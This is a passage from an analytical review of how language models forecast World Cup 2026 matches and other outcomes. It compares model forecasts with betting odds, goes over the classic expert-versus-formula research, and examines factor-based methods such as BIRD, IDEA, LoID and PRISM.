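A supporter of the first view could reply that the models read the team news and gave it too little weight. Bookmakers use such news, and their odds scored only 0.013 better than the average model with search, which limits how much the models can have missed. This limit is loose because the Brier score squares the errors, so a small difference in score leaves room for a sizeable bias towards favourites or against them. Suppose that the odds are exactly right and that a model overstates every favourite's probability by d, taking it equally from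 the draw and the underdog. This adds 1.5d² to the model's score. A difference of 0.013 then corresponds to an error of about 9 percentage points in every match, and the difference of 0.037 between the odds and the forecasts without search corresponds to about 16.

### The comparison with the market

Two hours before kick-off, Gemini with search scored 0.497, against 0.498 for the closing odds. For each match, Schröder and colleagues took odds from 15 to 25 bookmakers, removed each bookmaker's margin and used the median. The other six models scored between 0.500 and 0.529. The 95% interval for Gemini's lead runs from −0.006 to 0.008, and choosing the best of seven models after seeing their scores makes its lead look larger, so Gemini at best tied with the odds.

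A model that can search can find the market's odds, and if it copied them it would also score 0.498 without weighing anything about the teams. A tie with the market would be impressive if the model had reached it without using the odds.

The other World Cup studies have the same problem. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) ran four assistants with search on all 104 matches. Claude cited the market in every forecast, ChatGPT in 92% and Gemini in 12%, but even Gemini's probabilities had a correlation of about 0.97 with the market's. None of the four had a better Brier score than the market. Wang, Bian and colleagues included a bookmaker's handicap line in every prompt, which is the head start in goals that makes a bet on the weaker side roughly even. Their six models picked the bookmaker's favourite in 86% to 90% of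 matches. On average, the models picked the right result 63.9% of the time, slightly less often than the 64.4% they would have achieved by always picking the favourite.

*WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing how models weigh evidence. It gave nine systems the same package of squads, recent form, statistics and news, while four others searched for their own information. Three models took part in both versions. With search, all three picked a larger share of results correctly but did worse on a combined score that also covers line-ups and match events. The package included any available odds, however, so even the forecasts based on it don't show that the models weighed the evidence independently. The forecasts without search in Schröder and colleagues' study are a cleaner test.

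Those forecasts also help explain why the models agree so much. The average correlation between the seven models' probabilities was 0.943. Ding and colleagues found that their four assistants chose the same most likely outcome in 92% of matches, and suggest that the assistants were mostly restating the same market price. That can't be the whole explanation, because Schröder and colleagues' models agreed just as closely without search. Those models must have learned to rate the teams similarly in training.

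Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right. Averaging all seven models' forecasts improved on the typical model's Brier score by only 0.005. The models could also all make the same mistake. In each of 28 forecasts made before the tournament, they picked Portugal to win a group that Colombia won. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a bias towards favourites, since a model that exaggerated every market probability would still correlate almost perfectly with the market.

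### Did the models overrate favourites?

The direct test is to compare the probabilities that a model gives to favourites with how often they win. Schröder and colleagues did not analyse favourites separately, but their calibration analysis is close to this test. They averaged the seven models' forecasts and sorted them into five groups by stated probability, separately for home wins, draws and away wins. If the models overrated favourites, the high probabilities would be too high and the low ones too low. The home-win probabilities showed no such pattern, and the deviations overall showed no consistent bias. But each group covers only about 21 matches, so the margin of error is nearly 20 percentage points, and the analysis mixes forecasts made with and without search.

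Ding and colleagues provide closer evidence, from four assistants with search. All four were under-confident about the outcome they considered most likely, which was usually a win for the favourite. Claude's first choice came true in 66% of matches, and the average gap between its stated probabilities and its results was 11.6 points, so it must have given its first choices about 55% on average. The gaps for ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini were 11.1, 9.7 and 6.8 points. The assistants were under-confident even though testing a model on its own first choices is biased towards finding overconfidence, because the model's errors help determine which outcome it ranks first.

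The market's favourites also did better than their odds implied. Those with a market probability near 48% won 62% of the time, and those near 62% won 78%, while the heaviest favourites won about as often as expected. Favourites were lucky in this tournament, which explains some of the under-confidence in both the assistants' and the bookmakers' forecasts.

These figures need some caution because the two studies disagree about how often the market's most likely outcome occurred in the same 104 matches. Ding and colleagues report 71 times, and Schröder and colleagues report 66. This may be because Ding and colleagues used mostly opening odds, which could change the favourite in a few close matches, or because the researchers recorded some results differently. Counting five fewer correct picks for each assistant would reduce its under-confidence by about five points, leaving Gemini close to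 calibrated and the others still under-confident.

The assistants' explanations of their mistakes are what the first view would predict. After each match, Ding and colleagues gave them the final score and asked which factor they had overweighted. For wrong picks, they most often named the favourite's squad quality (40% of the time). One assistant had given Brazil a 55% chance against Norway. After Norway won 2–1, it said it had overweighted "Brazil's overall squad depth and pedigree". But the outcomes the assistants favoured happened more often than their probabilities implied, so this explanation fits individual defeats much better than the overall record.

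Lists of upsets can mislead in a similar way. All 13 systems in the study by Wang, Gui and colleagues predicted that Spain would beat Cape Verde by three or four goals, and the match ended 0–0. The market had given Spain an 89% chance of winning, and a team with that chance fails to win about one time in nine. Favourites sometimes fail to win, so forecasters who agree will sometimes all be wrong about the same match. Picking few draws is not a fault in itself either. The models in the study by Wang, Bian and colleagues picked only 8 to 14 draws when 27 occurred, but a draw is rarely the most likely single outcome, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would pick very few.

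At least in this tournament, the assistants also usually lost money when they bet against a favourite, letting other considerations override its strength. Ding and colleagues had them place virtual bets. Claude went against the market's favourite in 58% of its bets and lost 24% of the money it staked on those. ChatGPT and Gemini lost 14% and 12% on such bets. Only Grok made a profit, and it placed just five of them. Staking $100 on the favourite in every match would have made a profit of $1,041, a 10% return.

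Betting markets are an imperfect benchmark. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reviews evidence that they often underprice favourites and overprice outsiders, although researchers have found the reverse in some North American sports. Where the usual bias holds, a model that gives favourites a few percentage points more than the market does may be more accurate.

Forecasts made before the tournament give one hint of overrating. In *AI World Cup 2026*, Shianifar and Faiud (2026) asked ten assistants to predict the whole competition. For the group matches, the assistants' average stated confidence was 67%, and they got 60% of the results right. Shianifar and Faiud warn against treating this as a test of calibration, because each assistant attached its confidence to a predicted score and gave no probabilities for the other outcomes. Four of the ten chose Brazil, perhaps the most famous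 football team, as champions, and only one chose Spain, who won. But a tournament has only one champion, so these picks can't show that Brazil's fame influenced the assistants too much.

For forecasts without search, where reputation should matter most, nobody seems to have published the comparison between favourites' probabilities and their results. The data for it exist, since Schröder and colleagues have released their forecasts and the market probabilities. The favourite in each match should be the team that the closing odds favour, so that the model's own errors don't decide which team counts. The calculation is then

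average overrating = mean of (p − y),

where p is the model's probability that the favourite wins, and y is 1 if it won and 0 if it didn't. If a model gave favourites 66% on average and they won 60% of the time, it overrated them by 6 points. With 104 matches, the margin of error is about 9 points, so only a large bias would stand out. Replacing y with the market probability would give a much more precise answer, though one that inherits any bias in the odds. Running the calculation separately with and without search would show whether looking things up lowers the estimates for favourites.

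Even a clear positive result would not quite show that the models overweight reputation, because they might overrate all favourites. One could separate these explanations by comparing favourites that have the same market probability but differ in fame, such as a side with several world titles and one that has only recently become strong. If a model gives the famous side a higher probability, that side's reputation is probably raising the estimate beyond what the odds support.

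League football could supply enough matches for these tests. Schröder and colleagues planned to extend their study to the Spanish, English and German top divisions from August 2026. A full season of all three has 1,066 matches, which would cut the margin of error to about 3 points. No results from these leagues, or from a comparable test of newer models, seem to have appeared yet.

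## Third view: the weights should be fitted, not asked for

The third view is that a language model can judge single factors, such as a team's form, but the weight given to each factor should be fitted to past results. Psychologists reached much the same conclusion about human experts decades ago, and their experiments help show which errors fitted weights can correct.

### Experts against equations

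In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the main results. Meehl counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better. In one study, a clerk predicted 162 students' first-term college grades by putting their school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors had the same two figures, several more tests and an interview with each student, but did no better than the clerk.

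One experiment in the book comes especially close to the third view. Skilled judges read records of clients' first interviews and rated several factors. A crude formula combining these ratings had a correlation of 0.52 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) with the clients' later progress in 47 new cases. When the same judges predicted each client's progress directly from the same interviews, they did no better than chance and didn't agree with one another.

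Meehl generalised cautiously, because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in education or training, reoffending, or recovery from psychosis, and many gave little information about the experts' skill. But later research supported him. Grove and Meehl (1996) reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* and found that formulas were almost always at least as accurate as experts.

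In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) argues that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. He cites a 1972 study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had recorded did. Einhorn fitted the regression's weights to the patients' survival times, whereas PRISM takes its weights from the model's own judgments of the match.

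### A formula built from the judge

Data on outcomes are often missing, so Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested a kind of formula that doesn't need them. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used 11 scores from a personality test to judge how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg ran a regression that predicted that person's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the patients' true diagnoses. For 86% of the psychologists, the regression predicted the diagnoses more accurately than the psychologist did.

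A regression that imitates a psychologist's ratings can be more accurate than the psychologist because people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same test scores differently on different days. This variation has nothing to do with the patient, so it makes the ratings less accurate. The regression keeps the psychologist's usual way of weighing the scores and leaves out the variation.

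Goldberg's figures also show how little of the psychologists' error came from inconsistency. He used an equation from the lens model to break down their accuracy. For a linear formula built from a judge's ratings, it reduces to

accuracy of the formula = G × R.

R is the correlation between the true diagnoses and the predictions of the best linear formula, whose weights are fitted to those diagnoses. G is the correlation between that formula's predictions and those of the judge's formula. For the typical psychologist, R was 0.46 and G was 0.68, which gives the psychologist's formula an accuracy of 0.31. The psychologists' own ratings averaged 0.28. Perfect consistency raised the correlation by 0.03, and using the best weights as well would have raised it by another 0.15.

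Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that a formula built from judges' ratings will reproduce any misconceptions the judges share.

Averaging is another way to remove inconsistency. The average rating of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses. A regression built from that average did slightly worse, at 0.33, probably because averaging had already removed most of the random variation. Language models may gain even less from averaging. In Schröder and colleagues' World Cup study, averaging seven models barely improved on a typical one.

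### When rough weights are good enough

Dawes tested how much the exact weights matter by comparing judges with several formulas. Every formula gave each factor the right sign, so a higher aptitude score always counted in a student's favour. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome. Those in the last column come from cases that were not used to fit the regression.

| Prediction | Judges | Formula built from judges' ratings | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
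|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by university teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better. So the formulas built from judges' ratings seem to have succeeded because they were consistent and had the right signs, not because the judges knew which factors mattered most. Equal weights did better still, and beat even the fitted weights except in the psychiatric data, which had by far the most cases. The grade predictions used ten factors and only 90 students, and a regression with so few cases partly fits chance patterns in the sample.

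Equal weights can do well because moderate changes in the weights often have little effect on the order of the predictions. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though their weights are reversed.

This is more reassuring for someone who wants to rank applicants than for someone who needs a probability. With a base of zero, doubling every weight keeps the ranking the same but raises a 73% forecast to 88%.

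### BIRD and IDEA

In *BIRD*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied much the same method to a language model as Goldberg had applied to the psychologists. Given a decision, such as whether to build a charging station at a site, the model lists relevant factors and their possible values. It then assesses 128 random combinations of values in phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The researchers assigned these phrases fixed probabilities of 0%, 20%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 100%.

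BIRD assigns a probability to each value of each factor, converts these probabilities to log-odds and adds them to a base of zero, counting every factor equally. Values that favour the outcome start at 75%, neutral ones at 50% and unfavourable ones at 25%. An algorithm then adjusts the probabilities until the totals match the model's 128 answers as closely as possible. If the description of a real case doesn't determine a factor's value, BIRD averages over the possible values. This averaging treats the factors as independent, although a loan applicant with a high income is more likely to have a steady job.

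Feng and colleagues report that BIRD's probabilities agreed with human judgments on 30% more instances than direct estimates did. This is useful evidence that BIRD distinguishes stronger evidence from weaker, but it doesn't show that the probabilities match real outcomes, because people can share a language model's misconceptions.

IDEA, the method of He and colleagues, relaxes several of BIRD's assumptions. The language model first writes 20 descriptions of situations that would produce the outcome. It condenses them into factors that are either favourable (1) or unfavourable (0), and checks that each factor makes a difference and that together they cover the case. After collecting the model's assessments of up to 256 combinations, IDEA fits the regression

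log-odds = α + Σ βⱼfⱼ + Σ γᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ.

The base is α, and each fⱼ is 1 if a factor is favourable and 0 if it is not. The weight βⱼ is what a favourable factor adds, and the interaction γᵢⱼ is the extra amount added when two factors are favourable together. In the credit data, stable employment added 1.82 and an acceptable level of debt added 1.67. An applicant with both gained another 0.62, for a total of 4.11. A penalty pushes small interactions to exactly zero to keep the formula simple.

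Fitting this regression requires a number for each phrase, but the right number depends on how the model uses the phrase. IDEA therefore alternates between estimating the weights and estimating the numbers. It begins with values from psychological research, such as 85% for "likely". Suppose the model called a case "likely" and the current formula gives it 75%. The algorithm takes a value about halfway between, or 80%, as its working estimate for that case. It refits the weights to all the working estimates, then resets "likely" to the average estimate for the cases the model called "likely", within limits that keep the phrases in order. The values usually settle after 15 to 30 rounds.

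This makes the phrases fit the formula, but it can't show how often "likely" events happen, because the calculation includes no outcomes. If a model used "likely" for events that happen 60% of the time, its answers alone would not show that rate.

When a real case has unknown factors, IDEA has the language model fill them in together, given what is known, and repeats this 50 times. The forecast is the average of the formula's 50 results. Steady employment can therefore be more common in completed cases with a high income, which BIRD doesn't allow.

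A language model's answers can be inconsistent from case to case, even though it doesn't get tired. A study by He and colleagues compared 7,680 pairs of cases in which one case was better on at least one factor and no worse on any other. The model rated the better case as less likely to succeed in 12.4% of the pairs. Fitting a formula to all the answers can remove many of these reversals.

### How well IDEA predicts

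He and colleagues tested IDEA on five sets of yes/no questions. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first three methods use Qwen-3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For the direct answers, Qwen estimated each probability three times and the researchers took a majority vote. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reasoned step by step before answering.

| Data set | Questions | Direct answers | BIRD | IDEA | GPT-5.2 |
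|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigData22 (share prices) | 1,472 | 58.8 | 55.3 | 69.3 | 67.8 |
| German Credit (loans) | 1,000 | 63.0 | 59.2 | 68.9 | 68.2 |
| Common2Sense (common sense) | 3,672 | 93.0 | 91.7 | 95.1 | 95.0 |
| PLASMA (planning) | 1,178 | 81.1 | 79.9 | 84.5 | 82.9 |
| TODAY (order of events) | 895 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 75.8 |
| **Average** | | **73.2** | **71.4** | **78.6** | **77.9** |

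IDEA's lead over GPT-5.2 is only 0.7 points, which is about one standard error if the two systems make their mistakes independently. Its 5.4-point gain over direct answers from the same Qwen model is more informative. For smaller versions of Qwen-3, the gain was 1.5 points with 8 billion parameters and 0.2 with 4 billion.

The researchers also removed parts of IDEA one at a time. Accuracy fell to 71.0% without interactions, and to 71.8% with fixed meanings for the phrases. It also fell to 71.8% when IDEA filled in each unknown factor only once, at random if necessary, instead of averaging over 50 completions. All three are below the 73.2% for direct answers, so with this model IDEA beat direct answers only when it had all its parts. The share price data contributed more to each fall than any other data set, with accuracy there dropping from 69% to between 52% and 55%. Because IDEA's advantage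 depends this much on every part, it may not carry over well to new tasks.

The standard German Credit data contain 700 good borrowers and 300 bad ones, so a baseline that calls every borrower good would be right 70% of the time, slightly more often than IDEA.

These percentages show only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%. He and colleagues describe IDEA's probabilities as calibrated, but they tested this against people's judgments of 500 pairs of cases. For each pair, people had judged which case had stronger evidence or whether the two were equal. On a score where 1 is perfect, IDEA got 0.69, BIRD 0.52 and direct answers 0.39. This is good evidence that IDEA's ordering of cases is closer to people's than that of the other two methods, but it doesn't test calibration against real outcomes.

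### Telling a model to ignore a factor

If a direct estimate gives reputation too much weight, the obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore reputation. To test whether such instructions work, He and colleagues took 100 cases from each of three data sets and asked for estimates with a chosen factor favourable and then unfavourable, keeping the other factors the same. They did this with and without an instruction to disregard that factor. If the model had followed the instruction, changing the factor would not have changed its estimates.

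The three Qwen-3 models kept using the factor, and the instruction removed between 6% and 43% of its effect, depending on the model and the style of question. A factor that had moved the estimate by 20 percentage points would still have moved it by 11 to 19 points. The models did even worse when told to make one factor count a given number of times as much as another. These models are fairly small, and larger ones may follow such instructions better.

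IDEA can exclude a factor from its formula exactly, by setting the factor's weight and all its interactions to zero. But the factor can still affect the forecast indirectly, because the language model fills in any unknown factors from a description that includes the excluded one. If credit history is excluded, for example, a poor history could still lead the model to infer that the applicant has little collateral, which would lower the forecast.

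For team strength, zero would also be the wrong weight, so an editor has to know the right one. In one test, experts edited IDEA's factors and weights in 100 cases it had got wrong, which corrected 38 of them. Giving the same advice in words to a model that reasoned step by step corrected only 12. The experts could improve the forecasts because they brought in knowledge from outside the model. But the test left out cases IDEA had got right, so we can't tell from it how many correct answers the same edits would have spoiled.

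### Fitting to answers and fitting to outcomes

BIRD and IDEA fit their weights to the language model's own answers, so they can remove noise but keep any bias towards reputation that runs through all the answers.

Suppose a forecaster scores each match from −2 to +2 on squad quality, form and absences, with positive scores favouring the home team. The forecaster fits one regression to the results of many past matches and another to a language model's answers about made-up matches. The regressions are identical except that the second gives squad quality twice as much weight. In the match to be forecast, the home team has a much better squad but slightly worse form and more players missing.

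| | Score | Weight fitted to results | Contribution | Weight fitted to answers | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base log-odds | | | −0.20 | | −0.20 |
| Squad quality | +2 | 0.40 | +0.80 | 0.80 | +1.60 |
| Form | −1 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Absences | −1 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| **Sum** | | | **+0.10** | | **+0.90** |
| **Chance of a home win** | | | **52%** | | **71%** |

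If the weights fitted to results are right, the model's answers overstate this favourite's chance by 19 points and would understate an underdog's. For example, with all three scores reversed, the home team's chance is 38% using the weights from results and 21% using the weights from the answers.

Suppose the model's direct answers also vary at random around +0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.40. Their average squared error in log-odds is the squared bias plus the variance of the noise, or 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Fitting a formula to hundreds of answers could remove nearly all of the 0.16 from noise, but the 0.64 from bias would remain.

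This bias would be hard to detect with the usual measures of accuracy. If the three scores vary equally and independently, the two formulas' totals have a correlation of 0.95, so they put matches in almost the same order. Both formulas also make the home team the favourite in this match, so a comparison that counts correct yes/no answers, like the one for IDEA, would score them equally here, though their forecasts differ by 19 points.

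In credit data, real outcomes helped correct a language model's bias. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, found that the model's direct answers put 77% to 85% of borrowers in the "at risk" class. The imbalance disappeared when the model judged ten yes/no factors and a regression fitted to real outcomes combined them.

Fitting the weights to outcomes doesn't correct every effect of reputation. A language model may rate a famous club's squad too highly when it scores the factors. If squad ratings are unreliable in general, the regression will give squad quality less weight, but it won't correct the rating of one particular club. A forecaster could correct for this by adding fame as a separate factor. If famous clubs win less often than their ratings imply, the regression will give fame a negative weight.

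### How many past cases it takes

According to Dawes, a regression needs as many as 15 to 20 cases per factor before its weights predict better than equal weights. That means 45 to 60 matches for the three factors in the invented example, or 75 to 100 for PRISM's five headings. Butler and colleagues had 400 training cases for ten factors, or 40 per factor, which is well above Dawes's range.

It takes more cases to establish that a model gives one factor too much weight. The standard error of a weight in a logistic regression is roughly

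1 / √(n × p(1 − p) × variance of the factor's score),

where n is the number of matches and p is a typical chance of a home win. In the invented example, p(1 − p) averages about 0.22, and the variance is 2 if all five scores are equally common. Ten matches would give a standard error of 0.48, more than the true weight of 0.40. To have an 80% chance of telling 0.40 from 0.80, the forecaster would need about 110 matches. Strong squads also tend to be in good form, which makes the two effects harder to separate. If the other factors accounted for half of the variation in squad quality, the number would double to about 220.

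Fitting the weights is feasible for football, since one Premier League season has 380 matches. It is much harder for one-off political or economic questions, which may have few comparable past cases.

A forecaster with fewer results can keep the model's weights and fit a single multiplier for all of them, much as one version of Liang's football system does. In the invented example, the best multiplier would be about 0.58, which lowers the forecast from 71% to 61%. This removes about half of the error, but it also shrinks the weights on form and absences, which were already right.

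A more flexible approach is to use the language model's knowledge as a prior, a starting estimate for each weight that the data can change. *What LLMs Know but Don't Say* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, LoID. It gives the language model ten unfinished sentences per factor, such as "The impact of age on income is". For each sentence, it compares the probabilities the model assigns to "positive" and "negative" as the next word, and converts them to log-odds. The average of the ten log-odds is the starting weight, and their spread is its uncertainty. A Bayesian regression then updates the weights using real outcomes.

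In football, suppose that the prior weight for squad quality is the model's 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.30, and that fitting past results alone would give 0.40 on average. After ten matches, the combined weight would be about 0.69, and the forecast for the invented match would be 66%. After 110 matches, the weight would be 0.47 and the forecast 56%. After a full season, they would be 0.42 and 54%. The prior keeps the estimate stable while there are few results, and the bias it introduces shrinks as more arrive.

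Rezaeimanesh and colleagues tested LoID on 15 data sets, mainly to see how well it copes with unrepresentative data. They removed certain groups from each regression's training data, then tested the regression on a representative sample. On average, LoID recovered 42% of the performance lost by training on unrepresentative data. For predicting whether people had high incomes, it raised the AUROC from 0.41 to 0.75, compared with 0.81 for a regression trained on representative data.

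LoID made predictions worse in some cases. For predicting how customers would respond to a bank's marketing, it lowered the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.65. The 42% average counts such losses as no improvement, and including them would reduce it to about 34%. For predicting a power plant's output, starting every weight near zero cut the squared error from 515 to 24, but LoID's priors cut it only to 510. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues explain that the model's priors reflected roughly how temperature affects power plants, but not how strongly it affected this one.

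This weakness matters for reputation, because the balance between "positive" and "negative" measures a model's confidence in the direction of an effect, not the effect's size. Any model with knowledge of football will give a probability close to 1 that a better squad helps, and that probability may stay the same however the sentence is worded. LoID could then start with a weight that is too high and a prior standard deviation that is too small. If the prior standard deviation in the football example were 0.05 instead of 0.30, the weight would still be 0.76 after 110 matches, and the results would have corrected only a tenth of the bias.

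## Does splitting a forecast into factors make it more accurate?

Ten football matches are too few to show whether PRISM gives better forecasts than asking a model directly, but Nan and colleagues also tested it on 1,200 cases, with 150 positive and 150 negative cases from each of four public data sets. The models judged whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in 1994, whether a patient had heart disease, whether a patient would have a stroke, and whether a borrower would default. The next table compares PRISM's AUROC with that of the average of ten direct estimates.

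| Task | Model | Ten direct estimates | PRISM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.816 | 0.851 | +0.035 |
| Heart disease | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.806 | 0.816 | +0.010 |
| Stroke | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.813 | 0.814 | +0.001 |
| Loan default | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.636 | 0.655 | +0.019 |
| Income | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.864 | 0.876 | +0.012 |
| Heart disease | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.815 | 0.844 | +0.029 |
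| Stroke | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.835 | 0.826 | −0.009 |
| Loan default | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.528 | 0.654 | +0.126 |

PRISM ranked the cases better in seven of the eight comparisons, with an average gain of 0.028. Without Gemini's loan estimates, where the gain was 0.126, the average falls to 0.014. PRISM's figures have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03. If the two methods' errors were unrelated, the gain of 0.126 would be nearly three standard errors, and the gain of 0.035 only about one. Methods tested on the same cases usually make similar errors, which makes differences easier to detect, so the smaller gains may also be real, though none of them is convincing by itself.

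Gemini's direct estimates for loans scored barely better than guessing and well below those of GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model. With PRISM, both models scored about 0.65. PRISM's other large gain also came where direct answers were poor. When Nan and colleagues asked which of three varieties a wine belonged to, the most common of ten direct answers was right 45% of the time, compared with 61% for PRISM.

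These gains may not come from the factors. In the stroke data, PRISM used ten queries per patient, the same number as the averaged direct estimates, but each query contained ten pairs of cases, so PRISM collected 200 ratings instead of ten. It also showed the model real patients' details beside those of a fixed reference person, which may have kept the ratings consistent. If the model were perfectly consistent, the factors' contributions would add up to the difference between the patient and the reference person, so a simpler method could skip the factors and repeatedly ask for those two ratings side by side. Nan and colleagues didn't include this method, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from splitting the forecast into factors and how much came from comparing each patient with a reference person.

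PRISM did less well on hospital notes. Nan and colleagues used eight factors, such as overall health and recent treatment, to predict from 200 discharge summaries whether each patient would return within 30 days. PRISM's AUROC was below the best direct result for both models (0.630 against 0.641 for GPT-4.1-mini, and 0.659 against 0.672 for Gemini), although they write that it achieved "consistently higher performance". PRISM did have the best F1 score with both models. F1 measures how well a method finds positive cases without raising false alarms, but only at one chosen cut-off. With 200 patients, an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the hospital data don't show that either method is better.

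### What the base can and cannot fix

Changing the base doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC can't show whether PRISM's probabilities are too high or too low. In the tests above, the base came from the model's own direct answers about the reference person, so the overall level of PRISM's probabilities depends on the kind of estimate PRISM was designed to improve on.

To check calibration, the researchers had to correct for their balanced samples. Half of the patients in their stroke sample had a stroke, compared with 4.9% in the original data, so they gave each patient with a stroke a weight of 0.0487/0.5, or about 0.10, and each patient without one a weight of about 1.90. In a group of 30 patients, 20 of whom had a stroke, the corrected stroke rate is about 9%. Nan and colleagues report that PRISM's forecasts followed the corrected rates more closely than the direct estimates did, provided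 the base was suitable.

Direct estimates can have the same kind of adjustment. A standard way to recalibrate any set of forecasts is

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

The constant *a* raises or lowers every forecast, as PRISM's base does, and *b* makes the forecasts more or less extreme. Neither changes the ranking of the forecasts as long as *b* is positive. A fair comparison would use the same information to choose *a* for both methods.

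Changing the base also can't correct contributions that are too large. If they are all twice the right size, for example, PRISM might give two patients 88% and 12% instead of 73% and 27%. Lowering the base improves the first forecast but makes the second worse. Only a smaller b corrects both, and choosing b requires past cases with known outcomes.

### Ten parts or ten paraphrases?

Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, separated the effect of splitting a question from the effect of asking more questions. They tested nine models on three data sets: BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and PubMedQA (yes/no questions about biomedical research). They dropped two of the 27 pairs of model and data set because the models' output was unreadable, leaving 25.

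For the direct version, each model answered once and stated its confidence. For the factor-based version, the researchers wrote ten sub-questions for each data set, such as whether two sentences share much of their wording. The model answered each sub-question separately with a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers combined the scores using a logistic regression fitted to the correct answers. A third version replaced the sub-questions with ten paraphrases of the whole question.

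The next table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over the models. This measure is similar to F1 but covers every cut-off, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Method | BoolQ | MNLI | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 0.930 | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| Ten sub-questions, plain average | 0.844 | 0.462 | 0.813 |
| Ten sub-questions, fitted weights | 0.857 | 0.912 | 0.835 |
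| Ten paraphrases, plain average | 0.895 | 0.587 | 0.847 |
| Ten paraphrases, fitted weights | 0.928 | 0.945 | 0.890 |

The fitted sub-questions beat the direct answer in 4 of the 25 pairs, tied in 3 and lost in 18. Some losses were large. For GPT-4.1-mini on PubMedQA, the direct answer scored 0.953, the paraphrases 0.960 and the fitted sub-questions 0.667.

The count probably favours the direct answers slightly, because they have many ties and the measure scores ties too generously. GPT-5-nano's direct answers gave every case the same probability, so they didn't rank the cases at all, yet they scored between 0.81 and 0.83. A random order would score between 0.62 and 0.66, the share of positive cases. GPT-5-nano's scores are exactly halfway between that share and 1, as they would be if the calculation joined the points on the curve with straight lines. Six of the 18 losses are smaller than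 0.02 and could disappear with a better calculation, but the other 12 are at least 0.038.

Comparing sub-questions with paraphrases mostly avoids the problem, since both produce many different values. The paraphrases did better in 20 of the 25 pairs. So when a forecaster can make ten queries and has data for fitting, asking the whole question in ten ways seems better than asking about ten parts, at least on tasks like these.

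Sub-questions produced much finer gradations than direct answers. Direct answers typically had six levels of confidence at which someone could set a cut-off, while the fitted and calibrated sub-questions had 228. With only six levels, a bank that wants to decide its clearest 70% of loan applications automatically and send the rest to staff may have to automate either 55% or 80% instead. Asking the model for three decimal places didn't solve this, and it made the ranking worse in all six pairs where the researchers tried it. Finer gradations may also explain part of PRISM's gains, because AUROC counts a tie between a positive and a negative case as only half correct.

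Sun and colleagues studied tasks other than forecasting, in which the text usually contains the answer. A model that reads the whole text can notice something that ten fixed sub-questions miss. A direct estimate of a match's outcome has less of this advantage because a match preview can't contain the result.

### What factors add to a football forecast

Liang tested whether a language model could improve a statistical forecast by reading the team news and rating each side's attack and defence on a scale where 10 is the team's usual level.

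A match between Newcastle and Bournemouth shows how the ratings changed the forecast. The statistical model expected 1.65 goals for Newcastle and 1.40 for Bournemouth. The language model rated Newcastle's attack at 9.4 and Bournemouth's defence at 10.2. Liang's figures fit a simple rule, in which the learned multiplier of 2 becomes an exponent:

1.649 × (9.4 / 10.2)² = 1.40 goals for Newcastle.

The same rule would give Bournemouth 1.75, but Liang limited the size of each adjustment, and the system used 1.71. Bournemouth's chance of winning rose from 32% to 45%, and they won 2–1.

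Over 320 matches, the adjustments improved the log loss by only 0.14%. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecast gave the actual result. The statistical model had a log loss of about 0.99 on a later set of matches. At that level, a 0.14% improvement raises the typical probability of the actual result from 37.2% to 37.3%. In the last 99 matches, the adjustments made the log loss 0.24% worse. Liang concluded that a single multiplier can't suit both routine team news, which should hardly change a forecast, and the loss of a crucial player.

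A later version of the system prompted the language model to judge whether a first goal was more likely than a goalless draw. The answer was yes for all 150 matches, eight of which ended 0–0. That answer is reasonable every time, since most matches have goals, but a factor that never varies can't help distinguish one match from another. Liang also ran the language model after the season had ended, so its training data may have included some of the results, which would inflate even small gains.

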